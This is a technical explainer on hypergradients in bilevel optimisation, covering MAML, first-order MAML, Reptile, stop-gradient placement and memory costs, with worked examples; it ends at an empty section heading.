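# First-order approximations to hypergradients: stopping the gradient at an inner training loop

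## Training with an inner loop and an outer objective

Training a neural network normally means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, in small steps that reduce a loss. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network performs on some data. In some problems, one training run sits inside another. An inner loop takes K training steps and turns a set of starting weights into adapted weights. The outer objective is a loss computed on those adapted weights. An outer loop reduces it by changing the outer variable, which is something the inner loop depends on, such as its starting weights or its training data. This is called a bilevel optimisation problem.

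Gradient descent on the outer variable requires the hypergradient, or meta-gradient, which is the exact gradient of the outer objective with respect to that variable, including the variable's effect through the inner loop. Computing it takes more work as the number of inner steps grows. Many methods therefore treat some or all of the inner steps as constants when they differentiate, which takes less computation but gives a different result. The size of the difference depends primarily on where the outer variable enters the problem.

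### A plain case and its relatives

Suppose a network must learn to tell apart five kinds of object it has never seen, from one labelled photograph of each. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, a method that looks for starting weights that make this possible by training on many such tasks. The inner loop takes a few gradient steps on a task's five photographs. The outer objective is the adapted network's loss on other photographs of the same five kinds, and the outer variable is the starting weights φ, which all tasks share. The outer loop draws some tasks, runs the inner loop on each, and changes φ so that the same few steps would have led to a lower outer loss. On MiniImagenet, a benchmark with 64 image classes for training and 24 different ones for testing, the network classified 48.7% of new images correctly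 after one example per class. Conventional fine-tuning reached 28.9%, and guessing gives 20%.

Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, write the problem as

minimise over φ: E_τ [ L_{τ,B}( U_{τ,A}(φ) ) ]

Here τ is a random task, U_{τ,A} is the whole inner loop run on the task's training examples A, and L_{τ,B} is the loss on separate examples B. Because B is separate, starting weights that only lead the network to memorise A do not lower this loss.

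Hyperparameter tuning has the same structure. In *Far-HO* (Franceschi, Grazzi and colleagues, 2018), the inner loss is the training error, the outer loss is the error on held-out validation data, and the outer variable is a setting such as the strength of a penalty on large weights. It can also be a set of weights, one for each training example. *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) took 5,000 handwritten digits, corrupted the labels of half of them, and tuned one weight per example against a clean validation set; the procedure picked out the corrupted examples. At larger scale, *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) trains a second network to assign the weights. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) adds the network's architecture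 to the possible outer variables, though a discrete choice first needs a continuous stand-in.

The inner loop can also simulate an opponent. *BOME! Bilevel Optimization Made Easy* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists adversarial learning among the applications of bilevel optimisation. One version trains a model for fine-tuning resistance, meaning that a safeguard in the model survives when someone later fine-tunes the weights. The outer variable is the model's weights, the inner loop simulates an attacker who fine-tunes them, and the outer objective is low when the safeguard still works afterwards. The developer therefore wants the inner loop to fail, whereas Finn and colleagues trained for one that succeeds quickly.

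### The calculus

The gradient ∇ℓ(θ) of a loss ℓ with n weights θ is the list of its n partial derivatives. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent multiplies it by a small step size α and subtracts the result from the weights. The Jacobian of a function with m inputs and n outputs is the n × m matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j. The gradient is itself a function of the weights, and its Jacobian is the Hessian H, the n × n matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change.

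A network with a billion weights has a Hessian H with 10¹⁸ entries, so nobody computes it in full. Most methods need only the Hessian-vector product Hv for some vector v. Since Hv is the gradient of the number ∇ℓ(θ)·v with v held fixed, software can compute it by differentiating once more, without forming H.

Backpropagation is the usual way to compute gradients. Automatic differentiation software runs a computation forwards and stores the intermediate results, then works backwards from the output, multiplying derivatives by the chain rule. According to Engstrom and colleagues, this takes only a small constant factor more time than the computation itself, plus memory for the stored results. A stop-gradient makes the software treat a quantity as a constant, so sg(x) has the value x and the derivative zero. For example, x·sg(x) has the same value as x², but its derivative is x instead of 2x.

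### Deriving the hypergradient

Let θ_t be the weights after t inner steps, λ the outer variable, and ℓ_in and ℓ_out the inner and outer losses. With plain gradient descent each inner step is

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − α∇ℓ_in(θ_t, λ), for t = 0, …, K − 1

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the weights. The outer objective is F(λ) = ℓ_out(θ_K, λ). A change in λ can alter it directly or by altering θ_K, and the chain rule gives one term for each route:

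dF/dλ = ∂ℓ_out/∂λ + (dθ_K/dλ)ᵀ g, with g = ∂ℓ_out/∂θ at θ_K

The direct term ∂ℓ_out/∂λ is easy. The work lies in dθ_K/dλ, the Jacobian of the adapted weights with respect to the outer variable. Differentiating the inner step gives a recursion for it:

dθ_{t+1}/dλ = (I − αH_t) dθ_t/dλ − α∇²_{θλ}ℓ_in(θ_t, λ)

H_t is the Hessian of the inner loss at θ_t, and I is the identity matrix. The factor I − αH_t is the inner-step Jacobian: it converts a change in the weights before a step into the resulting change after it, and so carries forward whatever influence λ has had up to then. The last term adds fresh influence. It contains the mixed second derivatives ∇²_{θλ}ℓ_in, which give the change in the inner gradient when λ changes and the weights stay put. With B_t as shorthand for −α∇²_{θλ}ℓ_in(θ_t, λ), two inner steps give

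dθ_2/dλ = (I − αH_1)(I − αH_0) dθ_0/dλ + (I − αH_1)B_0 + B_1

so an influence that enters early passes through the Jacobian of every later step.

Franceschi and colleagues derive the recursion for any smooth update rule. This includes momentum and Adam, two common refinements of gradient descent, as long as θ_t also holds their running averages. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) notes the similarity to recurrent neural networks, where a gradient also passes back through many repetitions of one step. The formula also applies outside neural networks. Sanu, Aragón and Bessa (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)*, use it to tune engineering software that designs load-bearing structures.

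### Why unrolling needs every inner state

One can run the recursion forwards, alongside the inner loop. Memory then does not grow with the number of steps, but the program must store an n × m matrix, and the running time grows with m, the number of outer variables. This trade-off is worthwhile for a learning rate and a momentum coefficient (m = 2). When the outer variable is a full set of network weights, m equals n and the matrix is as large as the Hessian.

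The alternative is unrolling, which means backpropagating through all the inner steps. It carries only vectors. Start with e_K = g and c_K = ∂ℓ_out/∂λ, and for t = K − 1 down to 0 compute

c_t = c_{t+1} + B_tᵀ e_{t+1}

e_t = e_{t+1} − αH_t e_{t+1}

The hypergradient is c_0 + (dθ_0/dλ)ᵀ e_0. Each backward step requires one Hessian-vector product and a similar product with the mixed derivatives, regardless of the number of outer variables.

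The backward pass needs the derivatives at the inner weights in reverse order, from θ_{K−1} to θ_0, but an ordinary training program overwrites the weights at each step. Without θ_t, the program cannot evaluate H_t, unless the inner loss is quadratic and its second derivatives are therefore the same everywhere. Unrolling must therefore store all K inner states or recompute them. For a model with a billion weights at four bytes each, storing the weights from a thousand inner steps takes four terabytes, not counting Adam's averages.

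Recomputation reduces that memory use but takes more time. Engstrom and colleagues save a few states and replay training from the nearest one whenever the backward pass needs a state in between. When they apply this recursively, halving the run each time, 1,024 inner steps require on the order of 20 stored states and about 11 runs of the training instead of one. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) runs training with momentum in reverse and stores only the information that rounding would destroy, which cut memory 200-fold at a momentum of 0.9. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) differentiates through one segment of training at a time instead of the whole run. Where the inner loop runs to convergence, implicit differentiation replaces the backward recursion with a linear system.

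Even an exact hypergradient may not be useful, so saving memory is not the only reason to approximate it. When Engstrom and colleagues computed exact hypergradients for standard training routines, the values were often infinite and generally unhelpful, and they had to redesign the routines so that the outer objective varied more smoothly.

### Where the outer variable enters

Suppose a programmer wraps every inner update in a stop-gradient. The adapted weights keep their values, but the software now sees them as

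θ_K = θ_0 − α[ sg(∇ℓ_in(θ_0, λ)) + … + sg(∇ℓ_in(θ_{K−1}, λ)) ]

in other words as the starting weights plus a constant. Every second derivative drops out, dθ_K/dλ shrinks to dθ_0/dλ, and what is left of the hypergradient is

∂ℓ_out/∂λ + (dθ_0/dλ)ᵀ g

Whether that is worth anything depends on which of the two terms contains λ.

If the outer variable φ is the starting weights, then θ_0 = φ and dθ_0/dφ is the identity, so the second term is g, the gradient of the outer loss at the adapted weights. First-order MAML uses this gradient to update the starting weights. The stop-gradient must apply only to the inner updates. Applying it to all of θ_K also blocks the gradient through θ_0 = φ, which makes the result zero.

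If the outer variable appears only in the inner loss, both terms vanish, so the result is exactly zero whatever the data, and the outer variable never changes. This is normally the case in hyperparameter tuning. Franceschi and colleagues point out in *Far-HO* that the validation error does not depend explicitly on the hyperparameters. They affect it only through the trained weights.

A narrower cut avoids the zero. Sanu and colleagues set H_t to zero, so that each inner-step Jacobian becomes the identity, but keep the mixed terms B_t. For example weights this comes out very simply. Let the inner loss be the average of λ_i ℓ_i(θ) over N training examples. The mixed derivative for example i is then just that example's own gradient divided by N, and the approximate hypergradient for its weight is

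−(α/N) [ g·∇ℓ_i(θ_0) + … + g·∇ℓ_i(θ_{K−1}) ]

which contains no second derivatives with respect to the network's weights. Descent on the outer objective raises the weight of an example whose gradient points the same way as the validation gradient, and lowers it when the two conflict. For a single inner step nothing is missing: with K = 1 and a fixed start, this is the exact hypergradient.

A model with one weight illustrates these cases. The inner loss is ½(θ − a)², and training takes ten steps of size 0.1, each closing a tenth of the remaining distance to a. If λ is the starting weight, the true derivative of the adapted weight is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Stopping the gradient at the updates gives 1, which has the right sign but is nearly three times the true value. If λ is the target a and the starting weight is fixed, the true derivative is about 0.65. Stopping the gradient at the updates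 gives 0, while the narrower cut, which keeps each update's direct dependence on a, gives 10 × 0.1 = 1.

The outer variable can also appear directly in the outer loss. In an example from *Far-HO*, λ defines a feature extractor shared by all tasks, and the inner loop trains only a small classifier on top of it for each task. The adapted network uses λ to classify the validation images, so the direct term ∂ℓ_out/∂λ remains even with a stop-gradient on the inner updates. This term improves the features for the current classifiers, but it omits the effect of the features on which classifiers the inner loop learns. The same is usually true of architecture variables, because both losses use the same architecture.

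### Where the shortcut came from

Dropping second derivatives is older than MAML. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil et al., 2016) replaced the hand-designed update rule of the inner loop with a small recurrent network that receives the gradient of the loss and outputs the change to the weights. The outer variable is the network's parameters. These affect the weights at every step and hence all later gradients, so the exact hypergradient contains second derivatives of the inner loss. Andrychowicz and colleagues avoided these second derivatives by assuming that the incoming gradients do not depend on the outer variable. This still left a signal for training the network, because they held only the inputs of the update rule constant, not its output.

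The resulting optimisers beat tuned versions of Adam and three other standard methods on random ten-dimensional quadratic functions and on a small digit classifier, but they did not generalise to a classifier with a different activation function. Ravi and Larochelle (2017), in *Optimization as a Model for Few-Shot Learning*, trained an update rule together with the starting weights. According to Nichol and colleagues, both groups ignored second derivatives "without ill effect". The optimisers did work, but the exact hypergradient might have trained better ones. Finn and colleagues tested this for starting weights by training MAML with and without second derivatives.

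## First-order MAML: what it drops and what it saves

First-order MAML is MAML without second derivatives. Both methods run the same inner loop on the same examples, then compute the same outer loss. They differ only in the gradient the outer loop uses to update the starting weights, and therefore in how much computation and memory they need.

### The exact gradient

In MAML the outer variable φ is the starting weights. For a single task, write L_A for the loss on its training examples and L_B for the loss on its separate examples B. Neither loss contains φ directly. The direct term of the hypergradient is therefore zero, the mixed second derivatives vanish as well, and only the inner-step Jacobians I − αH_t remain, where H_t is the Hessian of L_A at θ_t. The Jacobian of the whole inner loop is their product

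dθ_K/dφ = (I − αH_{K−1}) ⋯ (I − αH_1)(I − αH_0)

The hypergradient is the transpose of this matrix times g = ∇L_B(θ_K), the outer gradient at the adapted weights. Transposing a product reverses its order, and Hessians are symmetric, so

∇F(φ) = (I − αH_0)(I − αH_1) ⋯ (I − αH_{K−1}) g

Unrolling evaluates this product from right to left, which takes K Hessian-vector products. Nichol and colleagues derive the same product for an inner loop that draws a new minibatch (a small random sample of examples) at every step, where H_t is the Hessian of the loss on the minibatch at step t.

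If φ moves by a small amount δ and the inner loop runs again, the adapted weights move by the product dθ_K/dφ times δ, which is usually not δ. Along a direction in which the inner loss has curvature h, one inner step multiplies the displacement by 1 − αh, so the inner loop soon undoes a change in a steeply curved direction and leaves a change in a flat direction almost intact. The exact gradient therefore gives little weight to changes that the inner loop would erase. Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019) point out in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* that the adapted weights depend less on the starting weights as the number of steps grows, and that this dependence eventually vanishes, which makes long inner loops hard to train through.

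### Replacing each Jacobian by the identity

First-order MAML puts I in place of every factor I − αH_t. The whole product becomes the identity, and what is left is

∇F(φ) ≈ g = ∇L_B(θ_K)

First-order MAML in effect assumes that moving the starting weights by δ moves the adapted weights by exactly δ. This follows from putting a stop-gradient on the inner updates. Nichol and colleagues note that the same holds for Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient before adding it to the weights.

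Multiplying out the exact gradient shows what the approximation drops. For two inner steps it is

g − α(H_0 + H_1)g + α²H_0H_1g

and first-order MAML keeps only the first term. Zhang, Jaeger Mountain and colleagues (2026), in *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation*, expand the product for any K. It has 2^K terms: g itself, K terms with one Hessian, K(K − 1)/2 terms with two, and so on. With five inner steps, the first-order gradient therefore leaves out 31 of 32 terms. That count overstates the loss when the step size is small, because a term with l Hessians carries the factor α^l.

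The approximation does not remove the inner loop from the gradient. The program still has to run all K steps, because g is the gradient at θ_K and not at φ. The outer update then applies this gradient to the original weights,

φ ← φ − β∇L_B(θ_K)

where β is the outer step size, and discards the adapted weights.

The one-weight model from the previous section shows the difference. Its inner loss is ½(θ − a)², and the inner loop takes ten steps of size 0.1. The outer loss is the same as the inner loss, the starting weight is 0, and the target a is 10. The inner loop moves the weight from 0 to 6.51, where the gradient is −3.49. With β = 0.1, first-order MAML moves the starting weight to 0.35. The exact gradient is 0.9¹⁰ times as large, so it moves the starting weight to only 0.12.

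Two programming errors turn first-order MAML into a different algorithm. The first is taking the gradient at the starting weight φ, which gives −10 and moves φ to 1. This is ordinary training on the pooled tasks, the case K = 0 with no inner loop. The second is applying the gradient to the adapted weight, which moves it from 6.51 to 6.86, and starting the next task from there, which amounts to fine-tuning on one task after another.

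When Finn and colleagues left out the second derivatives, MAML's accuracy on MiniImagenet hardly changed. They concluded that most of MAML's improvement came from using gradients at the adapted weights rather than from the second derivatives.

### The algorithm

Nichol and colleagues give first-order MAML as four steps:

1. Draw a task at random.
2. Starting from a copy of φ, take K inner steps on the task's training examples to obtain θ_K.
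3. Compute g = ∇L_B(θ_K) on the task's separate examples.
4. Pass g to the outer optimiser as if it were the gradient with respect to φ.

With several tasks per outer step, the program averages the gradients before the last step. A version that leaves the differentiation to software looks like this:

```
for each outer step:
    F = 0
    for each of M random tasks:
        theta = phi
        repeat K times:
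            d = gradient of L_A at theta
            theta = theta - alpha * stop_gradient(d)
        F = F + L_B(theta) / M
    phi = phi - beta * (gradient of F with respect to phi)
```

Deleting `stop_gradient` turns first-order MAML into exact MAML. Keeping it lets the software discard the intermediate results of each inner step as soon as the step ends, since no later calculation uses them.

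First-order MAML does not require automatic differentiation through the inner loop. A program can train an ordinary copy of the model for K steps, compute one more gradient, and pass that gradient to the original model's optimiser. Nichol and colleagues remark that first-order MAML is simpler to implement than most people had realised. In PyTorch, the function that computes gradients returns constants unless the programmer sets `create_graph=True`, so someone who forgets this option when writing exact MAML implements first-order MAML by accident, with no error message.

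The position of the stop-gradient matters if the inner optimiser uses weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a small fraction w at every step. The update then contains θ as well as d. In the code above, each step would multiply the derivative by 1 − w, so the result would be (1 − w)^K g. The result is exactly g only if the stop-gradient also encloses the decay term.

Treating the inner updates as constants also widens the choice of inner optimiser. Rajeswaran and colleagues note that unrolling Newton's method requires third derivatives of the loss, because the method itself uses second derivatives. Unrolling is impossible if the optimiser contains a step that has no derivative, such as a line search, which tries several step sizes and keeps one. First-order MAML needs only the weights that the inner loop produces. The outer optimiser can also raise the order of the derivatives. For their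 reinforcement-learning experiments, Finn and colleagues chose an outer optimiser that itself requires Hessian-vector products, and they estimated these from finite differences to avoid third derivatives.

### Other rules called first-order

The term "first-order" covers at least three different approximations. They are equivalent in some problems, but in others one gives a usable gradient while another gives zero.

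First-order MAML uses the identity rule, which replaces the Jacobian of the inner loop with the identity matrix and keeps the path from the outer variable through the starting weights.

The direct-term rule removes that path as well. *A Multi-directional Meta-Learning Framework for Class-Generalizable Anomaly Detection* (Roy, Mili and Boker, 2026) uses it to train a detector for kinds of network attack and abnormal heartbeat that are absent from the training data. The inner loop trains an encoder, which turns inputs into features, on normal data only. The outer variable is the classifier that takes those features as input, together with a temperature that scales its outputs. The outer loop trains them on normal data and 5 to 50 known anomalies per class.

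The classifier affects the outer loss both directly and indirectly, since the inner loop trains the encoder to suit it. Computing the indirect part of the gradient would require solving a linear system with the inner Hessian, which Roy and colleagues consider computationally demanding and numerically fragile. They instead treat the trained encoder as constant and keep only the direct part. The outer update is then ordinary classifier training on fixed features. In MAML, the outer loss depends on φ only through the inner loop, so the same rule would give a gradient of zero.

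Writers do not always distinguish these two rules. Rajeswaran and colleagues describe first-order MAML as ignoring the effect of the starting weights on the adapted weights. Taken literally, that is the direct-term rule, but their accompanying formula is the identity rule, and elsewhere they correctly describe the approximation as setting dθ_K/dφ to I.

The third approximation is the "pseudo first-order" hypergradient of Sanu and colleagues, the narrower cut from the previous section, which uses identity Jacobians but keeps the mixed derivatives B_t. In code the change is small. First-order MAML applies the stop-gradient to the finished inner gradient:

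```
d = stop_gradient( gradient of inner loss at (theta, lambda) )
```

Sanu and colleagues apply it to the weights before computing the gradient:

```
d = gradient of inner loss at (stop_gradient(theta), lambda)
```

In the second line, d still depends on λ, so a derivative with respect to λ remains. If λ is the starting weights and does not appear in the inner loss, the two lines have the same effect.

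| Rule | What remains of the hypergradient | If λ is the starting weights | If λ is only in the inner loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (first-order MAML) | ∂ℓ_out/∂λ + (dθ_0/dλ)ᵀg | g | 0 |
| Direct term only (Roy and colleagues) | ∂ℓ_out/∂λ | 0 | 0 |
| Pseudo-first-order (Sanu and colleagues) | ∂ℓ_out/∂λ + (dθ_0/dλ)ᵀg + ΣB_tᵀg | g | ΣB_tᵀg |

A learning rate is a special case, because it multiplies the inner gradient and does not appear inside the loss. The derivative of one inner step with respect to α is −∇ℓ_in(θ_t) when θ_t stays fixed. Both positions of the stop-gradient therefore give

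−[ g·∇ℓ_in(θ_0) + … + g·∇ℓ_in(θ_{K−1}) ]

which contains no second derivatives. Descent on the outer objective raises the learning rate if the inner steps have, on balance, gone in a direction that also lowers the outer loss.

For settings inside the loss, the mixed derivatives are second derivatives, which explains the word "pseudo" and limits the saving. Sanu and colleagues count about 4K + 2 evaluations of the inner loss per outer update with K inner steps. Running the inner loop and evaluating the outer objective takes 2K + 1, and the backward pass takes another 2K + 1. By the same count, first-order MAML needs 2K + 2, since it differentiates only the outer loss. With ten inner steps, it needs 22 evaluations instead of 42. In structural design, every evaluation includes a physics simulation.

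The pseudo-first-order rule needs less memory than unrolling. It replaces each Jacobian with the identity, so the backward pass multiplies every B_tᵀ by the same vector g, and the terms can be computed in any order. A program could run the inner loop once to find g, then run it again from the start and add up the terms as it goes, without storing earlier weights.

### Counting gradients, products and stored states

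Both versions of MAML compute K gradients in the inner loop and one outer gradient per task. Exact MAML then adds K Hessian-vector products. If one such product takes as long as c gradients, the time per task, in units of one gradient, is

exact: K + 1 + cK

first-order: K + 1

Rajeswaran and colleagues take 5 as a typical upper limit for c when software computes the Hessian-vector product by backpropagation, and they estimate that the product needs up to twice the memory of a gradient. As K grows, the ratio of full MAML's time per outer step to first-order MAML's approaches 1 + c. Dropping second derivatives therefore makes an outer step at most about six times faster, however long the inner loop is.

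Zhang and colleagues report that, after the inner loop has finished, the exact gradient of a model with d weights takes time of order Kd and the first-order gradient takes time of order d. They note that the inner loop itself also takes time of order Kd, though with a smaller constant, so the overall saving is less than K-fold.

Memory is different, because there the saving does grow with K. Besides the weights from every inner step, the backward pass needs the activations, the intermediate results of passing the data through the network. Activations usually take up much more space than the weights. A simple implementation keeps both for all K steps. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, give its peak memory as proportional to

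K(|A| + |θ| + |v|)

where |A| is the size of one step's activations, |θ| the size of the weights and |v| the size of the optimiser's own state, such as Adam's running averages. Gradient checkpointing reduces this. The program stores only the weights and optimiser state at each inner step, and recomputes the activations when the backward pass gets there. Peak memory falls to

|A| + K(|θ| + |v|)

at the price of some repeated computation. First-order MAML needs about |A| + |θ| + |v| in addition to φ, whatever the value of K.

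Suppose a model has 100 million weights at four bytes each, so one copy takes up 0.4 GB. The activations for one step take up 3 GB, and the inner loop runs ten steps of plain gradient descent, which has no optimiser state. We also assume that a Hessian-vector product takes as much compute as two gradient evaluations.

| For one task, K = 10 | Exact, everything stored | Exact, checkpointed | First-order |
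|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Hessian-vector products | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Time, in gradients | about 31 | about 31, plus recomputation | 11 |
| Copies of the weights, besides φ | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sets of activations | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory | 34 GB | 7 GB | 3.4 GB |

If the Hessian-vector product needs twice the activation memory of a gradient, the checkpointed version takes 10 GB instead of 7. At 100 inner steps, the three figures in the bottom row become 340 GB, 43 GB and 3.4 GB, while the ratio of the times barely changes. Processing several tasks per outer step multiplies the time but not the memory, provided the program handles them one at a time and sums their gradients.

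Few-shot learning needs only a handful of inner steps, but some problems require an inner loop that comes close to a minimum. Zhang and colleagues cite a standard result that gradient descent may take on the order of 1/ε steps to reach a point that is stationary to within ε. For a strongly convex inner problem, Rajeswaran and colleagues give a number of steps proportional to its condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Unrolling such an inner loop therefore takes more memory as the inner problem gets harder.

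### Measured savings

Finn and colleagues found that leaving out the extra backward pass sped up network computation on MiniImagenet by roughly 33%. The count above predicts a larger saving for any K above 1, even if a Hessian-vector product took no longer than a gradient. The network was small, with four convolutional layers of 32 filters each, so fixed overheads may have made up a good part of its running time.

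Rajeswaran and colleagues measured how computing time and memory use grew with the number of inner steps. Their network had to distinguish 20 handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset after five examples of each. Exact MAML's memory use grew linearly and filled a 12 GB graphics card at about 16 steps. Its computing time also grew faster than that of first-order MAML, which took only as long as the gradient descent that every method has to run.

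The 16-step limit comes partly from the implementation. Twelve gigabytes over 16 steps is about 0.75 GB per step, but a network with four layers of 64 small filters has only about 110,000 weights, which fit into half a megabyte. Nearly all of the memory must have held activations, and checkpointing would have removed most of them. Checkpointing helps less with large language models, because each stored copy of the weights is itself large.

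### Cheaper exact gradients

Since 2025, two groups have made exact hypergradients practical for much larger models. Kemaev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reduced the memory each inner step needs during the backward pass, and Engstrom and colleagues reduced the number of stored inner states.

MixFlow-MG, a method from Kemaev and colleagues, changes how software computes Hessian-vector products. The usual implementation backpropagates to get the inner gradient, then backpropagates again through that whole calculation, which requires storing intermediate results from the first pass. All the open-source packages that Kemaev and colleagues checked work this way. But the product of the Hessian H and a vector v is also the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v. Software can compute this rate in forward order, alongside the gradient, without storing the intermediate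 results. The answer is the same because the Hessian is symmetric. The change takes a few lines of code.

Kemaev and colleagues tested it on three kinds of outer variable: a learning rate for every weight, the starting weights as in MAML, and a network that assigns weights to training examples. The inner models were language models with 57 to 306 million weights, and the inner loop took two, four or eight steps. Memory and time both fell in every configuration that fitted on the hardware. Activation memory fell by about 75% in four fifths of the configurations and by more than 90% in the best case. The time per outer step fell by up to 25%, with a median of 12%.

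The memory saving grows with the number of layers, because the usual method keeps a buffer for every block of the network and MixFlow-MG keeps only one. For models of up to 16 billion weights, Kemaev and colleagues report reductions of about 90% on GPUs and 96% on TPUs. From a billion weights upwards, however, the usual implementation would have needed more than ten times the memory of any available device, so the baseline could not have been run. Part of the gain also comes from a separate improvement, storing the inner gradients to save a backward pass, which Kemaev and colleagues did not add to the baseline.

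These percentages refer only to activations. The memory for stored weights and optimiser states still grows with K. A model with 16 billion weights, trained with Adam at four bytes per number, has a state of 192 GB, so storing the state for eight inner steps takes about 1.5 TB.

Engstrom and colleagues address this part of the cost with REPLAY, which is the recursive replay from the previous section with k segments at each level instead of two. Naive backpropagation through a complete training run stores the result of every operation, which they say takes terabytes even for a small digit classifier. REPLAY stores on the order of k log_k K states and runs the training 1 + log_k K times. For 1,024 inner steps, k = 32 needs about 64 states but only three runs, compared with 11 runs for halving. Replaying works only if training is deterministic, so the program must fix the order of the data and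 every other source of randomness.

REPLAY can differentiate through thousands of training steps of models with billions of weights. Engstrom and colleagues used it to choose training data for a 2-billion-weight language model, which then performed better than it did when trained on all the data. They also used it to corrupt an image classifier's training data, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%. In both cases the outer variable appears only in the inner loss, so the identity rule would have given a gradient of zero.

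For starting weights, where the first-order gradient gives a signal, these systems narrow the gap between exact and first-order methods much more in memory than in time. With 1,024 inner steps and k = 32, REPLAY runs the inner loop three times and adds one Hessian-vector product per inner step. If each product takes as much compute as two gradients, an exact outer step takes the equivalent of about 5,100 gradient computations, compared with 1,025 for a first-order step.

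## Reptile: using the inner loop's displacement as the gradient

First-order MAML still computes one outer gradient at the adapted weights. Reptile, which Nichol and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead moves the starting weights part of the way towards the adapted weights, so the inner loop's displacement serves as the outer gradient and no outer loss is computed. Nichol and colleagues used a Taylor expansion to explain why this still finds weights that adapt quickly, and how first-order MAML can work without second derivatives.

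### The algorithm

Reptile repeats three steps:

1. Draw a task at random.
2. Starting from a copy of φ, take k steps of gradient descent or Adam on minibatches from the task to obtain θ_k.
3. Update φ ← φ + ε(θ_k − φ).

The outer step size ε is normally between 0 and 1. When an outer step uses several tasks, Reptile averages their displacements. Nichol and colleagues averaged over five tasks in their benchmark experiments and lowered ε linearly from 1 to 0.

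In the one-weight model from the previous sections, the inner loop moves the weight from 0 to 6.51. With ε = 0.1, Reptile therefore moves the starting weight to 0.65.

If the inner loop uses plain gradient descent with step size α, the displacement is the sum of the inner gradients g_1, …, g_k, up to a factor:

(φ − θ_k)/α = g_1 + g_2 + … + g_k

A program can pass this sum to Adam or any other outer optimiser as if it were a gradient. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Reptile* (2018), the method needs only black-box access to the inner optimiser. As with first-order MAML, the program never differentiates the inner optimiser. Reptile also does not need separate examples B for each task.

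With k = 1, the sum contains only g_1, the gradient of the task's loss at φ. Its average over tasks is the gradient of the average loss, so Reptile with one inner step is ordinary training on all tasks pooled together, or joint training. This no longer holds for k ≥ 2, because Reptile computes the later gradients at weights that have already moved towards one task.

Nichol and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small regression problem. Each task is a sine wave with a random phase and a random amplitude between 0.1 and 5. The network gets ten points on the wave and must predict the whole curve between −5 and 5. Because the phase is random, the waves average to zero everywhere, so a jointly trained network can do no better than output zero for every input. With Reptile's starting weights, the network also outputs roughly zero, but after 32 gradient steps on the ten points it outputs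 the right wave, even far from those points. The evidence is plotted example curves, not an average error over many tasks.

### The expansion for two gradients

Suppose a task supplies two minibatches with losses L_1 and L_2. Let G_1 and G_2 be the gradients of these losses at the starting weights φ, and let H_1 and H_2 be their Hessians at φ. The program computes the first gradient at φ itself, so g_1 = G_1. It then moves to φ − αG_1 and computes the second gradient there. Taylor's theorem gives

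g_2 = ∇L_2(φ − αG_1) = G_2 − αH_2G_1 + O(α²)

where O(α²) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as α².

Exact MAML takes one inner step on L_1 and multiplies the outer gradient g_2 by the inner-step Jacobian I − αH_1. First-order MAML uses g_2 alone, and Reptile takes both steps and uses g_1 + g_2. Up to terms of order α², the three gradients are

exact MAML: G_2 − αH_2G_1 − αH_1G_2

first-order MAML: G_2 − αH_2G_1

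Reptile: G_1 + G_2 − αH_2G_1

First-order MAML therefore drops only one of the two terms that contain a Hessian. It keeps H_2G_1 without computing any second derivatives, because the gradient at a point near φ differs from the gradient at φ by approximately the Hessian times the displacement.

The next step is to average over tasks and minibatches. Nichol and colleagues define

AvgGrad = E[G_1]

AvgGradInner = E[H_2G_1]

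Both minibatches come from the same task in the same way, so exchanging their labels changes no average. E[G_2] is therefore also AvgGrad, and E[H_1G_2] is also AvgGradInner. The average gradients are

exact MAML: AvgGrad − 2α AvgGradInner

first-order MAML: AvgGrad − α AvgGradInner

Reptile: 2 AvgGrad − α AvgGradInner

To this order, first-order MAML has the same average gradient as exact MAML with half the inner step size, and Reptile's average gradient is twice that of exact MAML with a quarter of the step size. Both results depend on the symmetry between the minibatches. If the inner and outer losses measure different things, E[H_2G_1] and E[H_1G_2] generally differ, and first-order MAML keeps only E[H_2G_1].

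### Why the second term helps

AvgGrad is the gradient of joint training, so any benefit beyond joint training has to come from AvgGradInner. Consider what a gradient step on the first minibatch does to the loss on the second:

L_2(φ − αG_1) ≈ L_2(φ) − α G_1·G_2

If the inner product G_1·G_2 is positive, the step also lowers the loss on examples it did not use. The larger the inner product, the more the network learns about the whole task from a few of its examples.

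By the product rule, the gradient of G_1·G_2 with respect to φ is H_1G_2 + H_2G_1, whose average is 2 AvgGradInner. Moving φ in the direction of AvgGradInner therefore raises the average inner product. All three methods do this, because AvgGradInner has a minus sign in their gradients and the outer loop subtracts the gradient. (Nichol and colleagues' prose names −AvgGradInner as the direction that raises the inner product, which has the sign reversed, but their formulas are correct.)

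Ordinary stochastic gradient descent also takes successive steps on different minibatches, so the same term should appear there. Nichol and colleagues suggested that this partly explains why fine-tuning a pretrained network works so well, and expected joint training followed by fine-tuning to remain a strong competitor to meta-learning. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) proves that, for small batches with sufficiently diverse gradients, the expected size of the extra term is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. *Implicit Gradient Alignment in Distributed and Federated Learning* (2021) compares K minibatch steps with full-batch gradient descent and finds that the minibatch steps also align the gradients of different minibatches.

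### Longer inner loops
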